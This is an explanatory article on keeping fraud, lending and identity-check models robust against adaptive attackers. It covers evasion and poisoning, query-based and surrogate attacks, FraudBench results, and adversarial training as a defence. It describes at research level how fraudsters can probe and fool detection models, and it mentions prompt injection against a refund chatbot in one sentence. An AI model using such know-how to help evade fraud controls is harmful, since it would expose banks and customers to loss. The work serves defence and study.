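# Keeping customer-facing AI decision systems robust against changing attacks

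## What is a customer-facing decision pipeline, and what would make it robust?

A customer-facing AI decision system uses a trained model to decide, for example, whether to approve a card payment or a loan, whether a selfie matches a passport, or whether to refund an order. Banks, lenders, shops and online platforms use these systems because their staff cannot read every request. Most requests are honest, but a few come from people who want the model to be wrong and keep changing what they send until it is. Defending against them is part of adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on trained models and defences against those attacks. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well fraud and credit models withstand attacks, reports that card payment fraud caused worldwide losses of $33.41 billion in 2024.

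A customer-facing decision pipeline turns a customer's input into features, uses a model to score them, and compares the score with a threshold to choose an action. Labeled cases are then used to retrain the model. The model is only one part of this pipeline, and attackers can target several points along it.

### One card payment, start to finish

Suppose a customer pays for a pair of headphones by card. Before the payment reaches any learned model, the terminal and a server at the card issuer check the card's status, the balance, the spending limit and, for chip cards, the PIN. Hand-written rules then deny payments that fit a known bad pattern. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the Université Libre de Bruxelles's open textbook, the Fraud Detection Handbook, gives the example of a rule that denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. Such rules must be fast and almost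 never block an honest customer's payment.

The remaining record contains little more than an amount, a time, a card and a merchant. Telling fraud from honest spending with that information alone is nearly impossible, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*. So the system adds context by computing features, the numbers that the model takes in, such as the customer's average spend, the number of payments on the card that day and the place of the previous purchase. The model turns these features into a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious payments. All this may have to happen within tens of milliseconds.

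A threshold turns the score into an action. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes the common arrangement with two thresholds. The system approves payments scoring at or below the lower threshold, refuses those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a human analyst. Many pipelines also use a step-up check, an extra test such as a one-time code or a selfie, given only to customers who look risky.

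Systems differ in when the model scores a payment. In the online-banking system described in *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework for Real-Time Online Banking Transaction Fraud* (2026), the model scores a payment before the money moves, so a high score can halt the payment or trigger more checks. In the card system that the Fraud Detection Handbook describes, the model scores a payment just after it has passed the blocking rules and gone through, so a high score is too late to stop that payment but can prevent further fraud on the card.

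The pipeline then needs a label, a record of whether the payment was fraudulent. The label comes quickly if an analyst phones the cardholder. Otherwise it comes when the cardholder notices a strange charge and complains. This label delay can be long. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that a working detection system had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most blocks came within a week to ten days.

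Labels are also incomplete, because the pipeline's own actions affect which ones it receives. If it wrongly refuses a payment, there is no transaction for the customer to dispute, so the data may not show the mistake. *FAA Framework* (2025) notes that some operators partly correct for this by manually reviewing a random sample of payments, whatever their score. Operators use the findings to write new rules or retrain the model. In the meantime, the model relies on older data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who exploit this delay by changing tactics while keeping the statistical profile of honest payments.

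### The same shape in other businesses

A loan application pipeline is much like the payment one. The input is a form, the features come from the form and a credit bureau, the action is to lend or not, and the label is whether the borrower repays, which the lender may not learn for years. In a refund system, the input is a complaint and perhaps a photograph, and the shop may never learn whether a claim it paid was true. A support chatbot that can grant refunds takes free text as input, which exposes it to prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's.

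Identity checks have the same structure, and attacks on them are well documented. In the second half of 2020, the American verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, which state agencies were using to pay out unemployment benefits. People wore masks, played videos of someone else or used deepfakes. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the same service in a $2.5 million scheme. Both cases appear in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

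*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks across lending, fraud detection, trading and identity verification. It groups them by whether they enter during training and updating, at the moment of decision, or in the monitoring and feedback that follow. It covers all three stages because automation makes small errors last. A wrong decision can trigger further automatic actions and can later be used as training data.

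### A vocabulary for attacks

The NIST taxonomy supplies most of the standard terms. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a model already in use makes the wrong decision, as the man in the wig did. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the data the operator uses to train or retrain the model, so that the model itself becomes faulty. In a payment pipeline, poisoning enters through the labels and the retraining.

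*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), written with the payments company Worldline, argues that evasion is a more pressing threat to card payments than poisoning. Fraudsters can rarely see the training set, and even a large gang would struggle to inject enough payments to matter among the millions that honest customers make. However, the paper notes that when operators retrain their models, they often give recent data extra weight, which lowers the number of payments a poisoner needs.

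Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attack uses only the model's answers. Real attackers are usually closer to black-box, but they may have partial knowledge, such as which features a bank computes but not how the model weighs them. White-box tests are still worth running because they show the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues include in these tests the adaptive attacker, who observes the defence and changes the attack in response.

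An attacker's knowledge matters less if the attacker can change few of the inputs. A mutable feature is an input field that the attacker can alter, such as the amount of a payment or the income stated on a loan form. Zeng and colleagues' FraudBench contrasts these with credit-bureau records, internal risk scores and account history, which the institution or a third party holds. Some features are also hidden from the attacker. Lunghi and colleagues observe that a fraudster normally cannot see a bank's count of recent frauds at each payment terminal. Attackers can partly control features built from a card's past payments, since they can add new payments but cannot erase old ones.

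The altered record must also make sense. A payment cannot have a negative amount, a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total, and a monthly loan instalment must match the loan's amount, interest rate and term. A feasible attack is a manipulated record that still obeys such rules. A simple validity check rejects records that break them before they reach the model.

### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

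Take a bank that handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the fraud and flags 1% of honest payments. Those rates sound good. A day's results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
| Total | 11,780 | 988,220 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,980 honest customers whom the model flags are false positives, and the 200 frauds that pass as honest are false negatives. Of the 11,780 alarms, only 1,800 are right, about 15%. The low figure comes from the base rate, the share of payments that are fraudulent at all. If $\pi$ is that share, $r$ the share of fraud that the model catches and $f$ the share of honest payments that it flags, the share of correct alarms is

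$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.002}{0.9 \times 0.002 + 0.01 \times 0.998} \approx 0.15.$$

If the same model were used on data where 20% of cases are bad, the share of defaults in FraudBench's Lending Club loan data, about 96% of its alarms would be correct. The percentage is higher because there are fewer honest people to flag by mistake.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides this. The bank's model is 98.98% accurate, but the bank would reach 99.8% if it turned off fraud detection and approved every payment, because its only errors would be the 2,000 frauds.

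Staffing adds a stricter limit. In large systems, investigators can check roughly 0.1% of payments by hand, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics*. At that rate, the bank could review about 1,000 payments a day, but it would get 11,780 alarms. It would have to either send most alarms to an automated response, such as a step-up check, or raise its threshold and let more fraud through.

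Researchers therefore prefer measures that concentrate on the alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of fraud that the model catches. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it is the PR-AUC. One standard way to compute the area is average precision, which lowers the threshold step by step and multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that step:

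$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k \ge 1} p_k \,(r_k - r_{k-1}), \qquad r_0 = 0.$$

Here $k$ counts the thresholds from strictest to loosest, and $p_k$ and $r_k$ are the precision and recall at threshold $k$.

The Handbook gives an example with ten payments, two of them fraudulent. Its model scores the frauds at 0.9 and 0.35, and two honest payments fall between them, at 0.45 and 0.4. A high threshold catches the first fraud with no false alarms, giving a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1. A threshold low enough to catch the second fraud also flags both honest payments, so recall rises to 1 but precision falls to 0.5. Average precision weights each precision by the gain in recall, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

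A perfect ranking has a PR-AUC of 1. A random ranking scores about the share of positive cases, which is 0.2 for the ten payments and 0.002 for the bank. A PR-AUC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how rare the fraud was. In FraudBench's four datasets, the positive share runs from 0.17% to 20%, so a score of 0.2 would be far better than random on the dataset with the lowest share but no better than random on the one with the highest.

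An older measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing always gets 0.5, and most of the area comes from thresholds that would produce far more alarms than investigators could handle. The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. On the Handbook's simulated payments, a decision tree of unlimited depth had a larger ROC area than a tree two levels deep (0.788 versus 0.763) but a much lower average precision (0.309 versus 0.496).

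### Robustness means surviving the best reply

All these measures score a model on a fixed set of past cases. An attacker is free to send something else.

Much research on images defines an attack as a change too small for a person to notice. This makes little sense for a payment. Nobody is looking at it, and the fraudster doesn't care whether the change is small, only whether it is worth making. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) accordingly describes attackers by their costs and gains, for example a fraudster with a fixed budget. In that spirit, let $x$ be the record that a fraudster would naturally send, $F(x)$ the set of feasible records the fraudster could send instead, $c(x,x')$ the cost of switching to $x'$, and $g$ the gain if the payment goes through. A rational attacker picks

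$$x^* = \arg\max_{x' \in F(x)} \big[\, g \cdot \Pr(\text{approve } x') - c(x,x') \,\big],$$

and stays away if even the best option loses money. A decision pipeline is robust if its expected cost stays low when attackers choose $x^*$. That cost includes the fraud that gets through, the honest customers whom the pipeline stops and the price of running the checks. Refusing everyone would end fraud, and it would not be robust in this sense.

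Accuracy on past data is different from robustness because it is measured on $x$, the records people sent before they had reason to change them. If a new trick cut the bank's catch rate from 90% to 50%, missed frauds would rise from 200 to 1,000 a day, but accuracy would fall only from 98.98% to 98.90%. Tolerance of random noise is also different from robustness. A mistyped digit or a missing field moves the record in no particular direction, and most directions are harmless, whereas an attacker looks for a harmful one.

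Treating detection as a game against an opponent who responds goes back to Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*. They assigned gains and losses to each side, then worked out the attacker's best move against an ordinary spam filter and the filter's best response. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence for spam word by word. The spammer looked for the changes that would get a message past the filter with the smallest loss, and made them only if that loss was less than the gain from delivery. In the simplest experiment, the spammer could only add words, losing 1 point for each and gaining 20 if the message was delivered.

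On a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer reacted and all 481 afterwards. It missed 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

For each incoming message, the improved filter found the spam messages that a rational spammer would have turned into that message, and added up their probabilities to judge how likely it was to be disguised spam. It missed 93 spam messages in the added-words test, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed with no attack, and blocked no legitimate mail. It missed 164 in the synonym test.

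A filter can handle natural drift, the change over time in the data a model receives, and still be vulnerable to attack. To imitate drift, Dalvi and colleagues trained the ordinary filter on one collection of email and tested it on another. Its performance fell only marginally, yet twenty well-chosen words could defeat the same filter. Dalvi and colleagues point out that models built to follow drift do not solve this problem by themselves, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

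The improved filter had favourable conditions, because each side knew the other's costs and nobody had tampered with the training data. It is also weak against a spammer who plays badly. By the paper's own formula, spam that its sender could easily have disguised, but didn't, counts as legitimate. When the two sides kept taking turns in the added-words game, they never settled. The words the spammer added became suspicious and fell out of use, then came to look innocent again and returned, and the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels.

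## How do attackers find a deployed model's weak spots, and how much damage can they do?

A card thief has to work out which payments a bank will approve without knowing how its model works, unlike the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game, who knew exactly how the filter worked. The thief can test payments on the live system, practise on a home-made copy of the model, or reuse an attack that already worked for someone else.

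### Learning from the outside

Researchers call the trial-and-error approach a query-based attack. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies of attacks on models that process tables of data, describes it as a loop. The attacker submits an input, observes the answer and uses it to choose the next input. The speed of the attack depends on what the answer reveals. An attacker who sees the system's score can tell whether each change helped a little, while one who sees only "approved" or "refused" learns nothing until a change crosses the threshold.

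In most research, the attacker can query the model freely before submitting the finished attack. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, point out that a card thief can't do this, because every probe is a real payment and the thief may lose the card if the payment is refused. Thieves have a limited number of cards, so each payment used to look for a better pattern leaves one fewer for exploiting a pattern that already works. A pattern may also stop working when the bank updates its model.

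The paper splits a payment into three parts, $x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)$. The thief controls $x_c$, which includes the amount, knows but cannot change $x_k$, which includes the card number, and cannot see $x_u$, which includes the card's payment history. The attack program uses $x_k$ to pick $x_c$, then receives a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if the system blocks it. Over many rounds, it shifts towards choices that earned rewards. The paper reports that this works on three datasets and against two detection systems, even without access to $x_u$. However, the paper assumes that the thief learns the result of each payment before making the next. If a bank scores payments just after they go through, the thief gets less useful feedback, because the card stops working some time later.

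A stand-in model, or surrogate, lets the attacker practise in private. The attacker trains a model on similar data, looks for records that fool it, and sends those records to the real system. This pays off only if the two models make the same mistakes. Researchers measure that with the transfer rate:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{altered records that fool both models}}{\text{altered records that fool the stand-in}}.$$

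Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, measured it on a public set of 284,807 European card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. Their stand-in was a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They took the frauds that it had caught and altered them with the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of a model's error shows, for each feature, whether raising or lowering it would make the model more wrong. The method moves every feature by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

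$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big),$$

where $J(x,y)$ is the model's error on a record $x$ whose true label is $y$. With $\epsilon$ set to 2.2, the share of fraud that the model caught fell from 92% to 56%. Fok and colleagues then sent 36 successful records to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and has no gradient to follow. It missed 34 of them, a transfer rate of 94%.

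So mistakes can carry over between very different kinds of model, though the conditions here favoured the attacker. Both models learned from the same payments, as if the attacker had stolen the bank's training set. A step of 2.2 is also large for this data. In one altered fraud, it moved a feature from −0.002 to −2.202. Most of the features are anonymous mixtures of the original fields, so there is no way to check whether a real payment could produce the altered record.

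Larger steps did not push the catch rate below 56%, but this probably reflects how the software computed the attack rather than a real limit. In a logistic regression with weights $w_j$, each step lowers the weighted sum for a fraud by $\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$, so a large enough step should get every fraud through.

For a real thief, the hard part is getting the data to train a stand-in model, because banks closely guard payment records with fraud labels. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues note that old data, or data from another institution, can work if its patterns are close enough to the target's.

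Attackers without labels can imitate honest customers instead. Since nearly all payments are honest, almost any leaked sample will show what honest payments look like. Imitating a particular cardholder is harder, because the thief must first see that person's past payments, for instance by putting malware on the cardholder's phone or computer. According to earlier research cited in the FRAUD-RLA paper, most thieves appear to ignore the cardholder's habits when they first use a newly stolen card.

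### What real attackers seem to do

Gradient attacks require the model's internal weights or a good substitute model, and it is unclear whether criminals use them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In their position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), they report finding no incident that stemmed from gradient calculations.

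They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords and other details. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and left them for human experts to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest, they found simple, decades-old tricks that an attacker can copy without knowing anything about the model.

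The same paper describes Facebook's four-layer spam detection system. The upper layers, not all of which use machine learning, stop bulk attacks, including attempts to probe the system with mass queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response is delayed and draws on several layers, so a blocked spammer may not know which layer was responsible, or that a model was involved at all. Attackers therefore learn much less from trying and adjusting than they do in most experiments. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, similarly object that academic work often studies a model in isolation, when in practice it is part of a larger pipeline.

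In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320, which against a card issuer would mean 320 attempted payments, and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort unless researchers also count people's time.

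Most research has focused on other questions. Among 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of those, 78 covered only deep learning, and just 3 gave any cost in dollars.

As the paper says, none of this proves that criminals never use gradients. An altered record doesn't show how its sender chose the changes, and an incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. The evidence is also several years old, although later work has not overturned it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still cites the lack of any concrete case.

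An attacker may not need gradients to find a model's weak spots. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random variations and keep whichever works best. FraudBench, the benchmark of fraud and credit models, includes such an attack, so researchers can use it to measure how much gradients help.

### Which altered records count?

All 53 studies in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review report how often an attack fooled the model. Only 44 considered whether the altered record was feasible, and 33 restricted the attacker to features that an attacker could plausibly change. Zeng and colleagues' FraudBench measures how much these two restrictions matter. It uses four public datasets:

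| Dataset | Records | Positive cases | Rules a valid record must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% fraud | None, because the features are anonymous |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% fraud | One card type per payment, no negative amounts |
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% default | Instalment formula, consistent account counts, one loan term |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% fraud | One state and one category per payment, values within range |

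The benchmark covers three types of model. The first, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and is commonly used for fraud detection. The second is a small neural network. The third is an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from XGBoost, the neural network and a logistic regression.

The main attack is a white-box attack on the neural network. It takes ten gradient steps and can change each feature by at most 0.1 on a standardised scale, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for a numerical feature.

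Lending Club's instalment rule shows why even such small changes can produce nonsense. For a loan of amount $L$, a monthly interest rate $r$ and a term of $t$ months, the monthly instalment must be

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L \, r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}.$$

A loan of \$10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of \$332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to \$9,500 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the application would fail a validity check, because the instalment should now be \$315.54. An attack that changes each feature separately will almost always break the formula linking them.

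Zeng and colleagues therefore ran the same attack under different protocols. In the unconstrained protocol, the attack can produce any record, valid or not. In the filtering protocol, they took those records and discarded the invalid ones afterwards. In the third, the attack had to respect the rules as it went along. After each step, the program repaired the record, for example by recalculating the instalment from the new amount, rate and term. They ran this last protocol twice, once with every feature open to change and once with only the mutable ones. The table gives the average number of valid records that changed the neural network's prediction:

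| Dataset | Invalid records filtered out afterwards | Rules respected during the attack | Rules respected, mutable features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the European card payments, the attack changed no predictions at all, and there were no rules to apply.

When an attack ignores the rules and the results that break them are filtered out, only 3.7 successes remain against the Lending Club model, because such an attack rarely satisfies the rules by accident. An attacker who knows how instalments work gets 2,832.3, about a tenth of the test set. A bank that tested its model by filtering would therefore badly underestimate the danger.

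### When the attacker controls the features that matter

The Lending Club attack had more valid successes when it could change fewer features because it no longer produced invalid records. Zeng and colleagues report that 73.2% of the successful changes were valid when the attack could change every feature, which means it changed about 2,830 predictions in all. When it could change only mutable features, it again changed about 2,830, and every record was valid. The restriction stopped the attack from breaking other rules, such as the one that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total, but it did not make the model any harder to fool.

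On IEEE-CIS, the same restriction to mutable features nearly stopped the attack. It altered 4.3 predictions, compared with about 198 when it could change every feature. Of those 198, 93.7 came from valid records.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast to where each model gets its information. The Lending Club model relies on fields that the borrower fills in, such as income and the loan's amount, purpose and term. In the online payments, much of the useful information is in internal features that a customer cannot edit. Feasibility and attacker capability are therefore separate limits, because a record can obey every rule and still be one the attacker cannot produce, as most of the 93.7 were. A bank could gauge its exposure without attack software by measuring how well its model performs using only the features that customers control, and how much worse it gets without them.

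The exact figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what an attacker can change. They describe their choice for IEEE-CIS as conservative, and a thief with access to more fields would do better than 4.3. For Lending Club, the benchmark keeps the original label and treats both a false income and a smaller loan request as deception, but a borrower who asks for a smaller loan really gets one and may be more likely to repay it. The benchmark also counts any changed prediction as a success, even when a good borrower now looks bad, although a fraudster gains nothing from that.

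### A ranking worse than chance

The count of successes depends on how many records cross the threshold. PR-AUC depends on the order in which the model ranks all the records, and it can collapse even if few predictions change. These are the neural network's scores:

| Dataset | No attack | Unconstrained attack | Rules respected, mutable features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | – |
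| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 |

The Lending Club score of 0.105 may not look like the worst of these, but random ranking would score about 0.2 there, because 20% of the loans default. The attacked model does worse than chance. In fact, it does about as badly as a model can. Suppose a model ranked every borrower who will default as safer than every borrower who will repay. If $\pi$ is the share of defaults, then by the time the lender has flagged a share $r$ of them, it has also flagged every good borrower. The PR-AUC is then

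$$\int_0^1 \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + 1 - \pi}\,dr = 1 - \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\ln\frac{1}{1-\pi},$$

which is about 0.107 for $\pi = 0.2$. So the attack turned the ranking almost completely upside down, and it did this with valid records and only the features that borrowers control.

Access to gradients made little difference. Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help, brought the neural network down to 0.109 on IEEE-CIS, 0.121 on Lending Club and 0.003 on Sparkov, close to the results of the unconstrained white-box attack. This fits what Apruzzese and colleagues saw in practice, since attackers who can do this much by trial and error have little reason to calculate gradients. Unlike a card thief, however, someone running Square Attack sees the model's score after each attempt and can try again without penalty.

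XGBoost held up better than the neural network on Lending Club. Square Attack changed about 290 of XGBoost's predictions and about 2,800 of the neural network's, although XGBoost's PR-AUC of 0.179 was still below chance. On IEEE-CIS, the protocol changed which model ranked first. The neural network did best under the unconstrained attack, with 0.109 against 0.037 for XGBoost, but XGBoost did best after filtering, with 0.548 against 0.432. The neural network's 0.432 is almost exactly its score with no attack, because filtering had removed the records that lowered it. The second comparison is therefore weak evidence of which model better withstands an attack.

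The damage also depends on which attack is used. On the European card payments, Square Attack left XGBoost with a PR-AUC of 0.774, while HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that uses only the model's decisions, reduced it to 0.002. A bank that had tried only Square Attack would have thought this model safe. Zeng and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on only some of the datasets because it takes a lot of computing time, and they do not use it to rank models.

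### How the defences did

FraudBench also compares three ways to protect a model. Adversarial training adds attacked records to the training data. FraudBench's version of input validation moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. The third method replaces the neural network with the ensemble. The table shows PR-AUC under attack. The attack was unconstrained on the European card payments, but on the other datasets it had to respect the rules and change only mutable features.

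| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input validation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on all three datasets that have rules. On Lending Club, it brought the score under attack to 0.316, slightly above the 0.308 that the undefended network achieved with no attack. The training used the same kind of attack as the test, at the same strength, so this result doesn't show how well the model would perform against a different attack.

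Input validation did not help on any dataset. That is unsurprising, because it checks for extreme values and the attack moves each feature by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

The ensemble column needs more care because, as Zeng and colleagues warn, it compares different models and does not measure a defence added to the neural network. The low scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov show that averaging several models does not guarantee safety. The high score on the European card payments is weak evidence for averaging, because the researchers sampled a tenth of each dataset at random and tested on a fifth of that. This leaves about 5,700 card payments, only ten or so of them fraudulent, so one more or one fewer fraud near the top of the ranking can change the score a lot. The undefended network's score of 0.598 has a standard deviation of 0.262 across runs.

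Most results come from only three such runs, each with a different random seed. The benchmark also uses a fixed dataset, so nobody adapts over time, no fraud pattern goes out of date and the bank never retrains. It also ignores the attacker's costs. Moving a feature by a tenth of a standard deviation counts the same whether it is free or requires a stolen account, yet the cost decides whether a real attacker would try. The results are best read as a stress test of the models, and they don't predict how much fraud a bank would suffer.

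### From wrong scores to lost money

Studies rarely measure the damage in money. Among the 53 that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, only one judged an attack by how much the bank lost. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) tries to fill part of this gap by attacking a neural network that predicts whether borrowers will default. The white-box attack could move each feature by up to 0.05 on a standardised scale, half of FraudBench's limit. It kept each feature within a plausible range but did not enforce rules that link several features, such as the instalment formula.

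The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.735 to 0.658. Larger changes did more harm. Limiting changes to 0.01 gave an area of about 0.712, while a limit of 0.10 gave about 0.56, not far from the 0.5 of random guessing.

The attack also damaged the model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 borrowers a 20% chance of default, about 20 of them will default. A lender needs accurate probabilities to set interest rates and reserves, even if the model ranks borrowers correctly. Baviskar measures calibration error by sorting the predictions into groups and averaging the gap between prediction and outcome, giving larger groups more weight. The attack raised this error from 0.045 to 0.081. With adversarial training, the error under attack was only about 0.03, but the ranking barely improved, with the area under the ROC curve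 rising from 0.658 to 0.666.

To turn the scores into money, Baviskar uses a standard formula from banking. The expected loss on a portfolio of loans is

$$\text{EL} = \sum_i \text{PD}_i \times \text{LGD}_i \times \text{EAD}_i,$$

where, for each loan $i$, $\text{PD}_i$ is the probability of default, $\text{EAD}_i$ is the amount that the borrower would owe at that point, and $\text{LGD}_i$ is the share of it that the lender would not recover. Under attack, the total rose by about 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units.

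This 5% shows how far the attack moved the lender's forecast, not how much money anyone stole, because the probabilities in the formula are the model's own predictions. The attack tried to make every prediction worse, which included making good borrowers look risky. A real fraudster wants to look safe, which lowers the forecast loss instead of raising it. On a \$10,000 loan where the lender would lose 60% in a default, a true default chance of 20% means an expected loss of \$1,200. An applicant who tricks the model into predicting 10% cuts the forecast to \$600, but the true expected loss is still \$1,200. If many applicants did this, the lender's forecast would improve as its loans got worse, and it would set aside too little money to cover the defaults.

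## What does adversarial training protect against, and where does it stop?

Adversarial training was usually the best defence for FraudBench's neural network, but Zeng and colleagues trained and tested the network with the same attack, whereas a real attacker can switch to a different one.

### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training adjusts a model until its average error on past records is small. Adversarial training aims for a small error on the worst version of each record that an attacker could send. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as a min-max problem:

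$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal settings, $L$ for its error on a record $x$ with true label $y$, and $S$ for the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner part finds the attacker's most harmful change, and the outer part finds settings that keep the error small despite that change. If the defender succeeds completely, no change in $S$ fools the model. In a payment pipeline, $S$ should contain the feasible changes to mutable features, because the guarantee doesn't cover any change the bank leaves out.

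Finding the exact worst change is usually too slow for a neural network, so the training program runs an attack and uses the best change it finds. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an image classifier with this loop:

1. Take a small batch of training examples, 32 in their case.
2. Attack 16 of them, using the model as it currently stands.
3. Replace those 16 with the altered versions, keeping the true labels.
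4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its error on the whole batch. Each altered example counted 0.3 times as much as an unaltered one.
5. Repeat with a new batch until the model stops improving.

The program has to attack afresh each time because every adjustment changes which alterations do harm.

The choice of attack matters too. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and returns to the allowed set if it strays outside. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same kind of network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

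Training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on attacks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested networks that read handwritten digits. An ordinary network misread 89.4% of digits altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training on random changes of the same size left the error at 86.2% or more, because the changes mostly cancelled out, while adversarial training cut it to 17.9%.

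### Moving weight away from what the attacker controls

A linear model shows what this training changes. Suppose a bank flags a payment when a weighted sum of three features is above 0. The thief can alter $x_1$ and $x_2$, but $u$ comes from the bank's own records. One fraudulent payment has $x_1 = x_2 = 0.2$ and $u = 0.3$, and two possible models give it the same score:

| | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Weight on $u$ | Score before attack | Score after attack |
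|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the thief can move each mutable feature by up to $\epsilon = 0.3$, the best attack lowers both. The score falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute mutable weights, which is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 for Model A and 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3 for Model B. As a result, Model A misses the fraud, but Model B catches it.

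Adversarial training favours models like B. In logistic regression, the error on a fraud with score $s$ is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the version under attack for a model whose features are all open to change. With only a set $M$ of mutable features, the error becomes

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-s + \epsilon \textstyle\sum_{j \in M} |w_j|\big)\Big).$$

When the mutable weights are positive, as here, the score after the attack is

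$$\sum_{j \in M} w_j (x_j - \epsilon) + w_u u.$$

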